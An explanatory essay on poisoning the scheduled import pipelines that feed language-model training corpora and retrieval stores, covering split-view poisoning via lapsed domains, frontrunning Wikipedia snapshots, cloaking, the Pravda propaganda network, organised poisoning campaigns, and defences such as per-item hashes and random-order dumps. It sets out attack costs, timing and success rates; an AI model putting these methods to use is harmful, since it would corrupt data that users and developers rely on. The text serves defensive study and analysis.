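# Attacks on the scheduled imports and update pipelines that feed language models

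## How data reaches a language model through scheduled imports

Language models work from collections of text far too large for anyone to read. Software fills these collections by batch import, a job that loads many records at once, usually on a schedule, and later jobs keep the copies up to date. Every such job relies on assumptions, such as that a web page has not changed since someone checked it, that a file is safe to open, or that whoever edited a record had the right to do so. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of data so that a model trained on it, or answering from it, behaves as the attacker wants. Scheduled imports are a natural route for data poisoning because often no person reads the records being imported.

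### Two kinds of store

Imported text ends up in a training corpus or a retrieval store. A training corpus is the text on which a developer trains a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The trained model then answers without looking anything up in the corpus. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. When a user asks a question, software fetches a few relevant passages from the store and gives them to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020 to help with models that invent facts or have outdated knowledge.

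The difference matters most when an operator has to remove a false record. Deleting the record from a retrieval store prevents the next answer from drawing on it, but deleting it from a training corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it.

Some web training data is checked much more carefully than the rest. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, distinguishes three cases. Some publishers distribute a curated list, such as LAION-2B, that points to content on other people's websites. Others collect the content of a site that many people edit, such as Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot twice a month. A snapshot is a fixed copy of a data collection as the import job read it at a given time or over a given period. The period matters for a large collection because the job reaches the last page some time after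 the first. The third case is a plain web crawl, which has no curator to notice a bad edit and no checked original to compare with a later copy.

One source can feed both training datasets and retrieval stores. The US National Library of Medicine updates PubMed, its database of biomedical citations and abstracts, every day. The *Dataset Card for PubMed* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, describes a copy of about 36.6 million records, packaged for training and last updated in December 2023. If the library has corrected a record since then, a model trained on that copy still learns the old version, while a retrieval store that loads the daily changes should soon have the corrected one.

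### One document, from wiki to answer

Suppose a hospital keeps a wiki, and one page gives the dose of a blood thinner. The wiki is the source. A connector, software that copies records from a source system into another store, logs in and fetches the page. According to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, the company offers more than 100 ready-made connectors for wikis, file shares, customer databases and similar systems, and once an administrator has set one up the copying runs by itself. Each item travels with its title, its web address and a list of who may see it. (Microsoft also describes, as an early preview, connectors that copy nothing and fetch content live when a user asks. These avoid stale copies, though they still depend on whatever the source contains at that moment.)

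Next a parser turns the file into plain text. A wiki page is fairly easy to parse. A PDF or a slide deck is harder, and the extracted text may differ from what a person sees on screen. The pipeline then cuts the text into passages. Hu, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Confundo* (2026) that a common method is to cap the number of words in each passage and tune the cap on a small set of test questions. The cap is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, long passages can obscure the point and short ones can break up its meaning. On the hospital's page, the dose might end up in one passage and the warning about kidney patients in the next.

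An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. *RAGOps* (2025) describes a design that cuts only text into passages and embeds images, audio and video whole. The vectors go into an index, which makes the store searchable. Some systems also index word frequencies.

All of this happens before anyone asks anything. When a doctor types a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector $q$, and the retriever scores each passage vector $v$ against it, often by cosine similarity:

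$$\cos(q,v)=\frac{q\cdot v}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The retriever picks the few passages with the highest scores, a second model may reorder them, and the software pastes them into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. In a purely vector-based system, the first selection depends only on the vectors, so a passage with the wrong vector is retrieved for the wrong questions, even if its wording is sensible.

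### Full imports and nightly changes

The hospital edits its wiki, so the copy has to be updated too. The simplest way is a full import, which reads everything at the source again. Once a year, the National Library of Medicine releases a complete set of PubMed records, called the baseline, and its *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations* advises users to overwrite their local data with it. The 2026 baseline contained 1,334 files, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026).

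Between baselines, the library posts daily files of new, revised and deleted citations. Loading one of these files is an incremental update, a job that loads only what has changed at the source since the last run. Users must load the whole baseline first, then the update files in numerical order, because a later file can replace records from an earlier one.

A job that runs against a live database usually finds changes with a change cursor, a stored marker of where the last run stopped, often a timestamp. Microsoft's *Implement a change detection policy* describes a job that queries the database for every item whose timestamp is equal to or later than the stored one, indexes those items, and stores a new timestamp for the next run. The job upserts each item, which means it replaces the record with that item's identifier if one exists and creates it if not. Deletions need a separate signal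 because a deleted item no longer appears among the changed ones. This signal is a deletion marker, a record that an item has been removed at the source, so that copies can remove it too. PubMed's deletion marker, "DeleteCitation", appears only in the National Library of Medicine's daily files, so a user who fetches records through the library's programming interface never receives it.

Importers can check incoming data with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change and is infeasible to forge. To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. Publishers often combine the two in a signed manifest, which lists the files or records in an import with their hashes. The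 NSA recommends using hashes for data in storage and in transit. It also recommends signing the original data and having every later revision signed by the person who made it.

Suppose the hospital belongs to a large group whose retrieval store holds 10 million records (wiki pages, guidelines, journal abstracts) and takes in 20,000 changes each night. The store is a little over a quarter the size of the PubMed copy on Hugging Face. Each night's load changes at most 0.2% of the store, but over a year the nightly jobs make 7.3 million writes, many of them to records that have changed before. Reading one night's changes at 30 seconds per record would take about 167 hours, the work of roughly 21 people on an eight-hour shift. Twenty altered records would make up one in 1,000 of that night's changes and one in 500,000 of the records in the store.

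A nightly schedule leaves some hours to check a batch, but some products leave almost no time. *eSapiens* (2025) reports that the connectors in its commercial platform pick up changes at the source every one to five minutes.

### What the pipeline takes on trust

Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, draw two trust boundaries in a pipeline of this kind. The first is where documents arrive from outside, since an attacker may have written them and the store will keep them. The second is where retrieved passages enter the prompt, since they can then directly influence the answer. They treat parsing, splitting and indexing as internal stages, which an attacker can reach only through data that enters earlier in the pipeline.

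That seems right for an outsider, but in *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) consider a compromised publisher, an insider who holds a signing key, or someone able to write to the store. These attackers can reach the internal stages directly. The paper examines a package of text that ships with ready-made vectors. Importers accept these vectors because computing their own can be slow. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to compute vectors for 950 passages.

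Six assumptions cover most of what can go wrong between source and answer.

| The pipeline assumes that | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| The copy matches what someone checked | The content at a web address changes after the check and before the download (split-view poisoning) |
| Editors correct errors before the copying | A snapshot captures a short-lived edit before moderators reverse it (frontrunning poisoning) |
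| Parsing is harmless | Opening the file runs code inside it, or the parser extracts text that no human reader sees |
| Identifiers and deletions are reliable | A false record arrives under the identifier of a good one and replaces it, or a deleted record stays in the copy |
| The writer has authority to write | An insider, or an outsider with a stolen credential, writes through the normal route |
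| The embedding matches its text | Whoever supplies the vectors pairs harmless text with a vector that brings it up for the wrong questions |

An importer can confirm one of these without confirming the others. A package can come from the right publisher and pass every hash check, yet still contain vectors that do not match their text. Anyone who can write to the source can also affect what is imported. The National Library of Medicine notes that an article's publisher has been able to edit most of the article's PubMed record since October 2016. A hospital that loads the daily PubMed files therefore relies on those publishers' account security as well as the library's.

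Researchers have studied attacks on stores much more than defences for them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 studies by the point in the pipeline where each mainly acts. It lists 64 attack papers, 42 of which focus on poisoning content before retrieval. Of the 56 defence papers, 4 work mainly on the integrity of the store, and the rest act later in the pipeline. Each paper is counted once, by its main contribution, so the 4 leave out defences that protect the store as a secondary measure. Counts of papers are also weak evidence of how often real attackers use these methods.

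### What counts as an attack on the pipeline

A RAG system can give a wrong answer without an attack on its pipeline. For example, an outside website might publish a wrong dose, which the import then copies accurately. Every assumption in the table may have held, and the only fault is one bad document. An attack on the pipeline makes an assumption fail, letting in content that the source's or importer's checks would have kept out. An attacker who can write directly to the store can also insert a passage whole, instead of having the pipeline divide it. Hu and colleagues found that planted documents often lose much of their effect once they are divided, because a cut can fall in the middle of the planted text.

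Poor data quality is harder to distinguish from an attack because the difference is intent, and the records may look the same. Duplicates, missing fields and honest mistakes all damage answers. The NSA suggests as a rule of thumb that gradual change in a system's performance more likely means drift, the ordinary movement of data away from what the model learned, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means an attack. I would not rely on this rule for imports. The guidance's own first example of drift is a field that switches from miles to kilometres, which could arrive in a single batch, and an attacker who adds a few records a night would cause gradual change.

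An instruction that a user types into a chat, such as an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules, does not pass through the import. Xu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey unless external content carries the threat or makes it worse. An instruction inside a stored document falls within the survey's scope. It arrives by import and stays in the store, and the person whose question retrieves it may have done nothing unusual.

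### What automation adds

A scheduled job runs the same way each time, so if an attacker finds an assumption that fails on Monday, it will probably fail on Tuesday as well. Repeated imports can also undo a repair. If an operator deletes a false record from the store but not from the source, the next full import will restore it, as will the next incremental update after someone edits the source record.

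One import can also reach many readers. In Microsoft's system, content copied by a connector becomes available in the company's chat assistant, enterprise search and custom agents to every user with permission to see it. A wrong dose on one wiki page could then appear in several products. Training extends the reach further, since the NSA warns that a model built on a compromised one may inherit the problem. This reach does not determine how many altered records it takes to change a model's answers.

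Bad data persists in the copy until an import picks up the correction made at the source, and some jobs never pick up deletions. In its connector FAQ, Microsoft explains that an incremental run leaves deleted items in the index and that only a full run removes them. Elsewhere, it advises administrators to schedule either kind of run less than 14 days apart so that the system detects deletions and changes sooner, though going by the FAQ, only the full run would help with deletions. If the hospital group discovers a bad batch after 30 nights, about 600,000 writes will have followed it, nearly all of them legitimate.

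## When the downloaded copy differs from the one that was checked

Each entry in the LAION-2B list pairs the web address of an image with a caption, so anyone training on it must download the images from millions of websites. Publishers release lists rather than the images because the images would take too much storage, or because copyright and privacy rules stop them from distributing copies. LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, has about five billion entries, and its images fill several hundred terabytes.

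The list of addresses stays the same after publication, but the websites can change at any time. In a split-view poisoning attack, the content someone later downloads from an address differs from the content the publisher checked when listing it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) and calculated what it would cost on ten datasets. Their measurements date from 2022 and 2023.

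### Why a fixed list is open to attack

The attack depends on a few facts about the web, most of which Carlini and colleagues measured. One is that a domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site, lapses if its holder doesn't pay to renew it. The researchers looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May and August 2022 and counted a domain as expired if every lookup failed. Expired domains hosted 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B's English list, released in 2022, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of mostly celebrity photographs. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on its release day in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

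Anyone can register an expired domain name and then control what every old URL on that domain returns. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. (These figures come from the paper's text, but a table in the paper, updated in 2023, gives minimums of 0.01% to 0.61%.) Control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

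Buying a domain achieves nothing if people have stopped downloading the dataset. To find out, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a download only if a single network address asked for at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for such images. Even so, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Every request for an image received a "not found" error, so the study altered nobody's data. A real attacker could have served any image, and would not have needed to guess when people would download, since the holder of a domain controls every later download. (Timing matters much more in the paper's other attack, on Wikipedia snapshots.)

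The last condition is that downloaders do not compare what they receive with what the publisher saw. None of the modern datasets in the study came with cryptographic hashes of its images. Some recent projects describe other checks. *Theia* (2026) describes software that downloads 100,000 images from the address list of Incidents1M, a set of labelled photographs. The software confirms that each file arrived whole and replaces dead links with others from a reserve of 1.7 million. A complete image from a domain's new owner would pass this check. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a much larger download, which had processed 371.8 million of 940.9 million addresses from the DataComp collection at one count. The project tracks how many files arrive and how many of those decode and pass quality limits, such as a minimum size.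 Neither count measures whether the images are still the originals.

### What altered images did to a model

An attacker who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are part of the fixed list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing images alone would affect OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that learns to match images with captions. They picked captions from LAION-400M whose images were hosted on domains costing $1,000 in total, then replaced 1,000 of those images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. The attack succeeded 60% of the time at making the model mistake a chosen image for a particular kind of object, and more than 90% of the time at making the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a chosen image as unsafe.

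The attack needed only 1,000 images, and $60 would have bought 41,000, but the 1,000 had to have captions that suited the attacker's target. Most images on cheap domains don't have such captions, so the attack can't be assumed to cost only a couple of dollars.

The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, and among the domains hosting more than ten of its images, they found one whose images were visibly different. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image by August 2022. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.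 This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale by then. A small attack is harder to rule out, since the inspection could easily have missed 1,000 images spread over many domains, and the search does not cover the four years since.

Criminals buy lapsed domains in bulk. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* describes research by the security company Infoblox on a group that controls more than 10,000 domains and has spent an estimated $7 million on expired names. The group wants the visitors and search ranking that come with an old name, and it uses some of the domains to control malware. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) recounts a case closer to split-view poisoning. An analytics service closed in 2014, but some online shops kept loading its code. Someone later registered its lapsed domain and used it to steal card details at more than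 40 shops. Like the users of an image list, the shops had assumed that an address would keep returning what it returned when they added it.

### What carries over to text

The datasets in the study pair images with text, and success rates for image models do not carry over to language models, but the gap between check and download exists for both. Suppose the hospital group approves 500 outside guideline pages in January and fetches them again every night. If a medical charity lets its domain lapse in June, the next owner controls what the store receives from those pages. Text is more exposed than images in one respect, because the owner of a domain controls the whole text of its pages. In an image dataset, the owner controls only the image, since the caption stays in the publisher's list.

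Most large text corpora instead distribute saved copies of web pages. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much open training data, works this way, so someone who buys a domain can affect later crawls but not old releases. Some datasets fall in between, such as OBELISC, a collection of web documents that mix text and images. It came without cryptographic hashes, even though it appeared after Carlini and colleagues had first released their paper.

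### A hash for each item

The obvious reply is to publish a fingerprint of every item. Let $x$ be the content at an address when the publisher lists it, and $x'$ the content that someone later downloads. The publisher adds the hash $h = H(x)$ to the list. The downloader computes $H(x')$ and discards the file unless

$$H(x') = h$$

If a dataset includes a cryptographic hash of each file, a downloader that checks the hashes will discard any file a domain's new owner has changed, because forging a match is infeasible. Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes to the publisher of every dataset they studied, and two Conceptual Captions datasets and four from LAION now include them. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

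Published hashes help only if the software checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could check them, and the PubFig script required the user to run a separate step. The hashes also have to cover the downloaded content. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of each image's address and caption, which would still match if the image changed. The list of hashes must also be genuine, which a signed manifest is meant to ensure.

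Someone also needs to have kept the original files. Nobody had saved the LAION-400M images as they were at release, so the researchers had only their embeddings. By their measure, 175 million of the 408 million images had changed within about five months. A hash computed from a later download would match whatever the websites were serving by then, including any images an attacker had already swapped in.

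The larger drawback of a strict hash check is lost data. Carlini and colleagues compared the 3.3 million images of Conceptual Captions, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would reject 62% of the images still available. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode images, which changes the hash. Since the researchers' search had found no attack on this dataset, nearly all of those 1.8 million rejections were probably false alarms. Nobody could investigate so many, so the downloader would discard the files without learning whether any were malicious.

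Lost images may also differ from those that remain. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images that failed to download from CommonPool, a large web-scraped dataset, with 1,000 that downloaded. The missing images were larger on average, showed more faces and matched their captions better, though the differences were slight. The study looked at dead links, but discarding images that fail a hash check might skew a dataset in a similar way.

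Hash checks would probably work less well for text than for images. A page's hash changes whenever the date or an advertisement on it changes. An importer could hash only the main text, but a nightly job is meant to collect changes to that text. If the hospital accepted only pages that matched hashes recorded in January, it would block the charity's corrections along with an attacker's edits.

### Why a more tolerant check does not solve it

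A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks. Resizing an image barely changes its hash, so a check based on perceptual hashes would discard far fewer harmless copies. The COYO-700M dataset came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that such hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

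A text check that tolerates small edits will probably also accept a page on which someone has changed a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. That change may matter more to a patient than much larger edits.

Another option is to check who controls the domain. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* proposes blocking requests to recently registered domains, and notes that administrators have no standard way to learn that a domain they rely on has expired. For an address list, this would mean skipping any domain registered after the list came out. The search for attacks on Conceptual Captions suggests that this would discard much less data than checking hashes would. Among domains hosting more than ten images, the researchers found only three with both changed images and a new registration. Two of those still belonged to their original owners, who had let the name lapse and then recovered it. The rule would miss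 an attacker who breaks into a website, because the registration stays the same.

A secure connection does not replace this check. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the lapsed domains they bought, as any new owner can. A previous owner's certificate can also remain valid after a domain changes hands. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* describes a study that found servers still presenting 7,300 certificates for domains that new owners had since registered.

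### Pages that only crawlers see

An open web crawl has no checked original to hash. Carlini and colleagues also point out that legitimate pages can change with no realistic limit between visits by a crawler, the program that collects the pages.

A page can also differ between two visitors at the same moment because of cloaking, which *A Whole New World* (2025) defines as serving different content based on the visitor's identity. A person who checks a cloaked page in a browser may see ordinary text while a crawler receives something else. Cloaking can defeat a check made on the same day, whereas split-view poisoning requires time to pass between the check and the download.

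Different treatment of crawlers is not suspicious in itself. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. Cloudflare also offers AI Labyrinth, a tool that wastes unwanted bots' resources by leading them into a maze of machine-generated pages, according to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian-language summary of other reporting. An importer who treated every such difference as an attack would reject many ordinary publishers.

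It is also hard to tell which copy of a page a chatbot used. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers placed unique strings on their own websites and traced those that chatbots repeated. Many chatbots seemed to take content from search engine results instead of visiting the sites. One chatbot, Solar, visited using software that identified itself as an ordinary browser. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that AI search services share fetched pages between users' accounts and mostly ignore websites' instructions on how long to keep a copy. An investigator who opens the live page after a wrong answer may therefore see different text from the copy the service used, even if nobody used cloaking. None of these measurements shows how many websites deliberately serve false text to crawlers.

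### The Pravda network

A campaign can also publish falsehoods openly and in bulk. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites repackage material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers while appearing independent. Carlini and colleagues considered defending open crawls by trusting a pairing of image and caption only if it appears on many websites. The network undermines this defence, because a similar rule for text would give its claims extra weight unless the importer knew that one operation ran the sites.

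Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, call the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they describe it as a way to corrupt language models from within. The Alliance for Securing Democracy goes further, stating that major chatbots' training data already includes the network's content. It cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard put 15 false stories to ten chatbots. Testing only the answers doesn't show whether a chatbot learned a story in training or had just found it in a web search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing Pravda sites as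 sources, which fits a search better than training.

A year later, the same research group, the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, tried to test directly whether a model had trained on propaganda. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers searched Common Crawl for propaganda, then gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had not been further trained as a chatbot. If the model continued an article nearly word for word, it had almost certainly seen the text in training.

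| Text | Found in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Article on Ukrainian "biolabs" by the Russian broadcaster RT, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Continued nearly word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Main article pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Page shells without the article text | Not reproduced |
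| Press release by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, which Glassbridge sites carried | Text readable by the crawler | Continued nearly word for word |
| English-language Pravda pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, since most postdate the model's training data |

Common Crawl's crawler missed the text of the Glassbridge articles by accident. The text appears only after a browser runs the page's script, and the crawler does not run scripts.

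The RT result is the clearest evidence that propaganda entered a model's weights, though the model may have learned the article from copies on other websites. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to show that a page in Common Crawl is not necessarily used in training. That is true, and Meta does filter its data, but a model can also train on an article without being able to recite it.

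For Pravda itself, the evidence shows only that its pages reached the crawl. DFRLab expects them to skew future models "almost certainly", but its findings don't support that much confidence. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion items, so 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of one release even if they all appeared in it. They could still matter on a narrow subject that few other websites cover. Whether they do depends on how many pass the developer's filters and how the model responds to them.

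### From a web page to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text would survive if an attacker planted it in comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that the comment appears in the text extracted from the crawl, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

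$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages in Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in archived pages with planted text and ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The resulting share, 0.13%, is about twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia. Most of the loss happens at the filters, which remove about 94% of the pages. These filters screen for poor or non-English text but do not check facts. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference the researchers do not consider significant.

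The estimate comes from a simulated attack on one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter. It probably also overstates how many pages an attacker could reach, because archived copies do not always show spam protection. An operation that runs its own websites, as Pravda does, needs no comment form, so only the later steps would apply to it. Planting text in advertisements worked much less well, because scripts load most advertisements after the page opens and their text never reached the crawl, much as with the Glassbridge articles.

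### Campaigns to corrupt crawled text

In 2026, opponents of AI companies began organising campaigns to corrupt training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, started in January and aims to get the companies' crawlers to collect text that damages the models trained on it. Futurism repeats a claim, made by a source to the technology site The Register, that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. It is unknown how many websites take part or whether any model has trained on the text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are a difficult target because developers filter and review their data before training, but it gives no measurements of how well the filters work.

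A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning began the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success came in June, when AI-generated results on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026) explains in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the group had been spreading an invented story about Vice President Vance dying of rabies. He blames the result partly on this campaign and partly on the AI making false connections between sources. DuckDuckGo's tool uses other companies' models to answer from search results, so the story most likely came from retrieved pages, without any change to a model's weights.

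Reports of such cases often confuse the two routes, training and web search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website, ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, chatbots were repeating the claim. They almost certainly found the article through a web search, not in their training data as the post's title suggests, because a day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a new model on it and release the result.

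## When a snapshot keeps an edit that the source has already reversed

If an import job copies a page while a false edit is live, the snapshot keeps the false text even if editors remove it from the source minutes later. A chatbot that searches the web, by contrast, can find the corrected version.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits this gap. Let $t_e$ be the time of the edit, $t_c$ the time when the job copies the page, and $t_r$ the time of the reversal. The snapshot contains the false text when

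$$t_e < t_c < t_r$$

Suppose the hospital group's nightly job copies a public medical wiki at 2:00. Someone changes a dose to a wrong one at 1:50, and a volunteer changes it back at 2:20. In the morning the store still has the wrong dose. A doctor who follows the link under the model's answer will find the correct dose on the wiki, which makes the error harder to explain.

The attacker needs only a few minutes of the editing access that an open wiki gives everyone, rather than the lasting control of a web address that split-view poisoning requires.

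### Why a predictable schedule matters

Carlini and colleagues, who described both attacks, trace this one to predictable snapshot schedules, delays in moderation, and snapshots that nobody corrects after publication. A simple calculation shows how these work together. Suppose a job copies a page at regular intervals of length $T$, and a false edit stays live for a shorter time $d = t_r - t_e$. If the edit comes at a random moment, the chance that the job captures it is

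$$P(\text{captured}) = \frac{d}{T}$$

If a job copies the source at intervals of $T$, an edit made at a random time and reversed after a shorter time $d$ has a $\frac{d}{T}$ chance of being captured. For an edit that lasts 2.5 hours, the chance is about 10% with a nightly job and 0.35% with a monthly one. A captured edit stays in the copy until the next run, a time $T$ later, so a random edit spends an average of $\frac{d}{T}\times T = d$ in the copy. For ordinary vandalism, infrequent copying therefore does no more harm on average than frequent copying, because it captures fewer bad edits but keeps each one longer.

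An attacker who knows the schedule can raise the chance of capture to nearly 1, and the edit still stays in the copy for the whole interval $T$. For an edit that lasts 2.5 hours at the source, knowing the schedule multiplies the average time in the copy by up to about 10 with a nightly job and up to 288 with a monthly one. Predictability therefore matters most for the large, infrequent snapshots that developers use for training.

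The other two conditions are also necessary. If editors reversed every false edit at once, $d$ would be zero and an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the schedule. If the publisher later corrected its snapshots, the false text would reach only people who downloaded them before the correction.

### The Wikipedia study

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on Wikipedia because so much training text comes from it. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early and influential language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large open training corpus. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages, so developers download official snapshots instead. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, calls them dumps.

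In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each run took nearly a day, during which several parallel jobs each copied a share of the articles in order of ID number. The order and pace hardly changed between runs, so Carlini and colleagues could use public records to predict when a job would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They could reconstruct the true copying times only to within 27 minutes on average, so they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour.

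The researchers studied existing Wikipedia edits rather than planting false text to see how long it lasted, which would have harmed the site. They searched editors' comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for words that usually mark a reversal. They assumed that each reversal was aimed at the edit just before it and measured the time between the two. About 35% of reversals took more than 30 minutes, and about 32% took more than an hour.

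The researchers then combined the two sets of measurements to estimate, for each article, whether a false edit would have been present when the article was copied. They knew each copying time only as a range, so they used the earliest possible time to judge whether an edit came too late, and the latest possible time to judge whether editors would already have reversed it. On these cautious assumptions, 6.5% of English articles were exposed. The 32% figure suggests that an attacker who could reliably place an edit an hour before the copy would succeed closer to a third of the time.

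The 6.5% figure is the share of edits that would have landed in the snapshot if an attacker had tried every article once. It doesn't show that someone could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia in one snapshot, because trying every article on English Wikipedia would take more than six million edits in about a day. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted about 174,000 revisions on the whole site on 15 March 2026. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect edit limits and IP address bans to prevent an attack on that scale.

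An attacker with a short list of articles is more realistic. If each of 20 edits had an independent 6.5% chance of landing, the chance that at least one landed would be

$$1 - 0.935^{20} \approx 0.74$$

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. The researchers chose the best timing with hindsight, though they think an attacker with more data could do about as well. They also allowed only one attempt per article, when a real attacker could try again. The reversals they counted probably include many ordinary disagreements between editors, and editors may reverse crude vandalism faster than they settle those. The data also exclude false edits that nobody noticed, because they contain only edits that someone reversed. Without a live test, the net effect of these errors is hard to know.

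### Other languages

The same analysis covered 35 other languages, and 22 of them were easier to attack than English. The exposed share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the greater exposure of smaller Wikipedias mainly to timing, though having fewer moderators may also play a part. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when the snapshot job will reach a page. Larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates similar to English.

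The lowest figures are not very reassuring. On a quiet Wikipedia, long gaps between edits make it hard to tell afterwards when the job copied a page, so the cautious method gives a low estimate. The researchers think this explains the very small figures for Slovak and Slovenian. None of the researchers actively contributed to any Wikipedia, and their lists of words for reversals were incomplete.

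Training data for these languages also tends to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, so in many of them there would have been little other text to offset an altered article.

### Copying pages in random order

The first defence that the researchers proposed to Wikimedia was to copy pages in random order. An attacker would still know when the run begins but not when it will reach a particular page. Suppose the run takes 24 hours and the attacker edits a page as it starts. If editors need 2.5 hours to notice, which the paper gives as the average for English Wikipedia, the attack fails whenever the job reaches the page after that. The chance of failure is

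$$1-\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90$$

Random order would cut the attacker's chance of success by about two thirds, to about 10%, if the baseline is the 32% of reversals that take more than an hour. Measured against the 6.5% figure, random order would appear to help the attacker. That comparison is less fair because the 6.5% rests on cautious assumptions about copying times that the 10% doesn't depend on.

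The calculation also uses the average repair time for every page. The table shows what happens to an edit made at the start of the run, depending on how long it stays on the site. The last column shows the result under the second defence, described later, which waits a day after copying and then applies any reversals made in that time.

| Editors reverse the edit after | Chance that a random-order run captures it | Does a one-day hold remove it? |
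|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3% | Yes |
| 2.5 hours | 10% | Yes |
| 12 hours | 50% | Yes |
| 3 days | 100% | No |
| Never | 100% | No |

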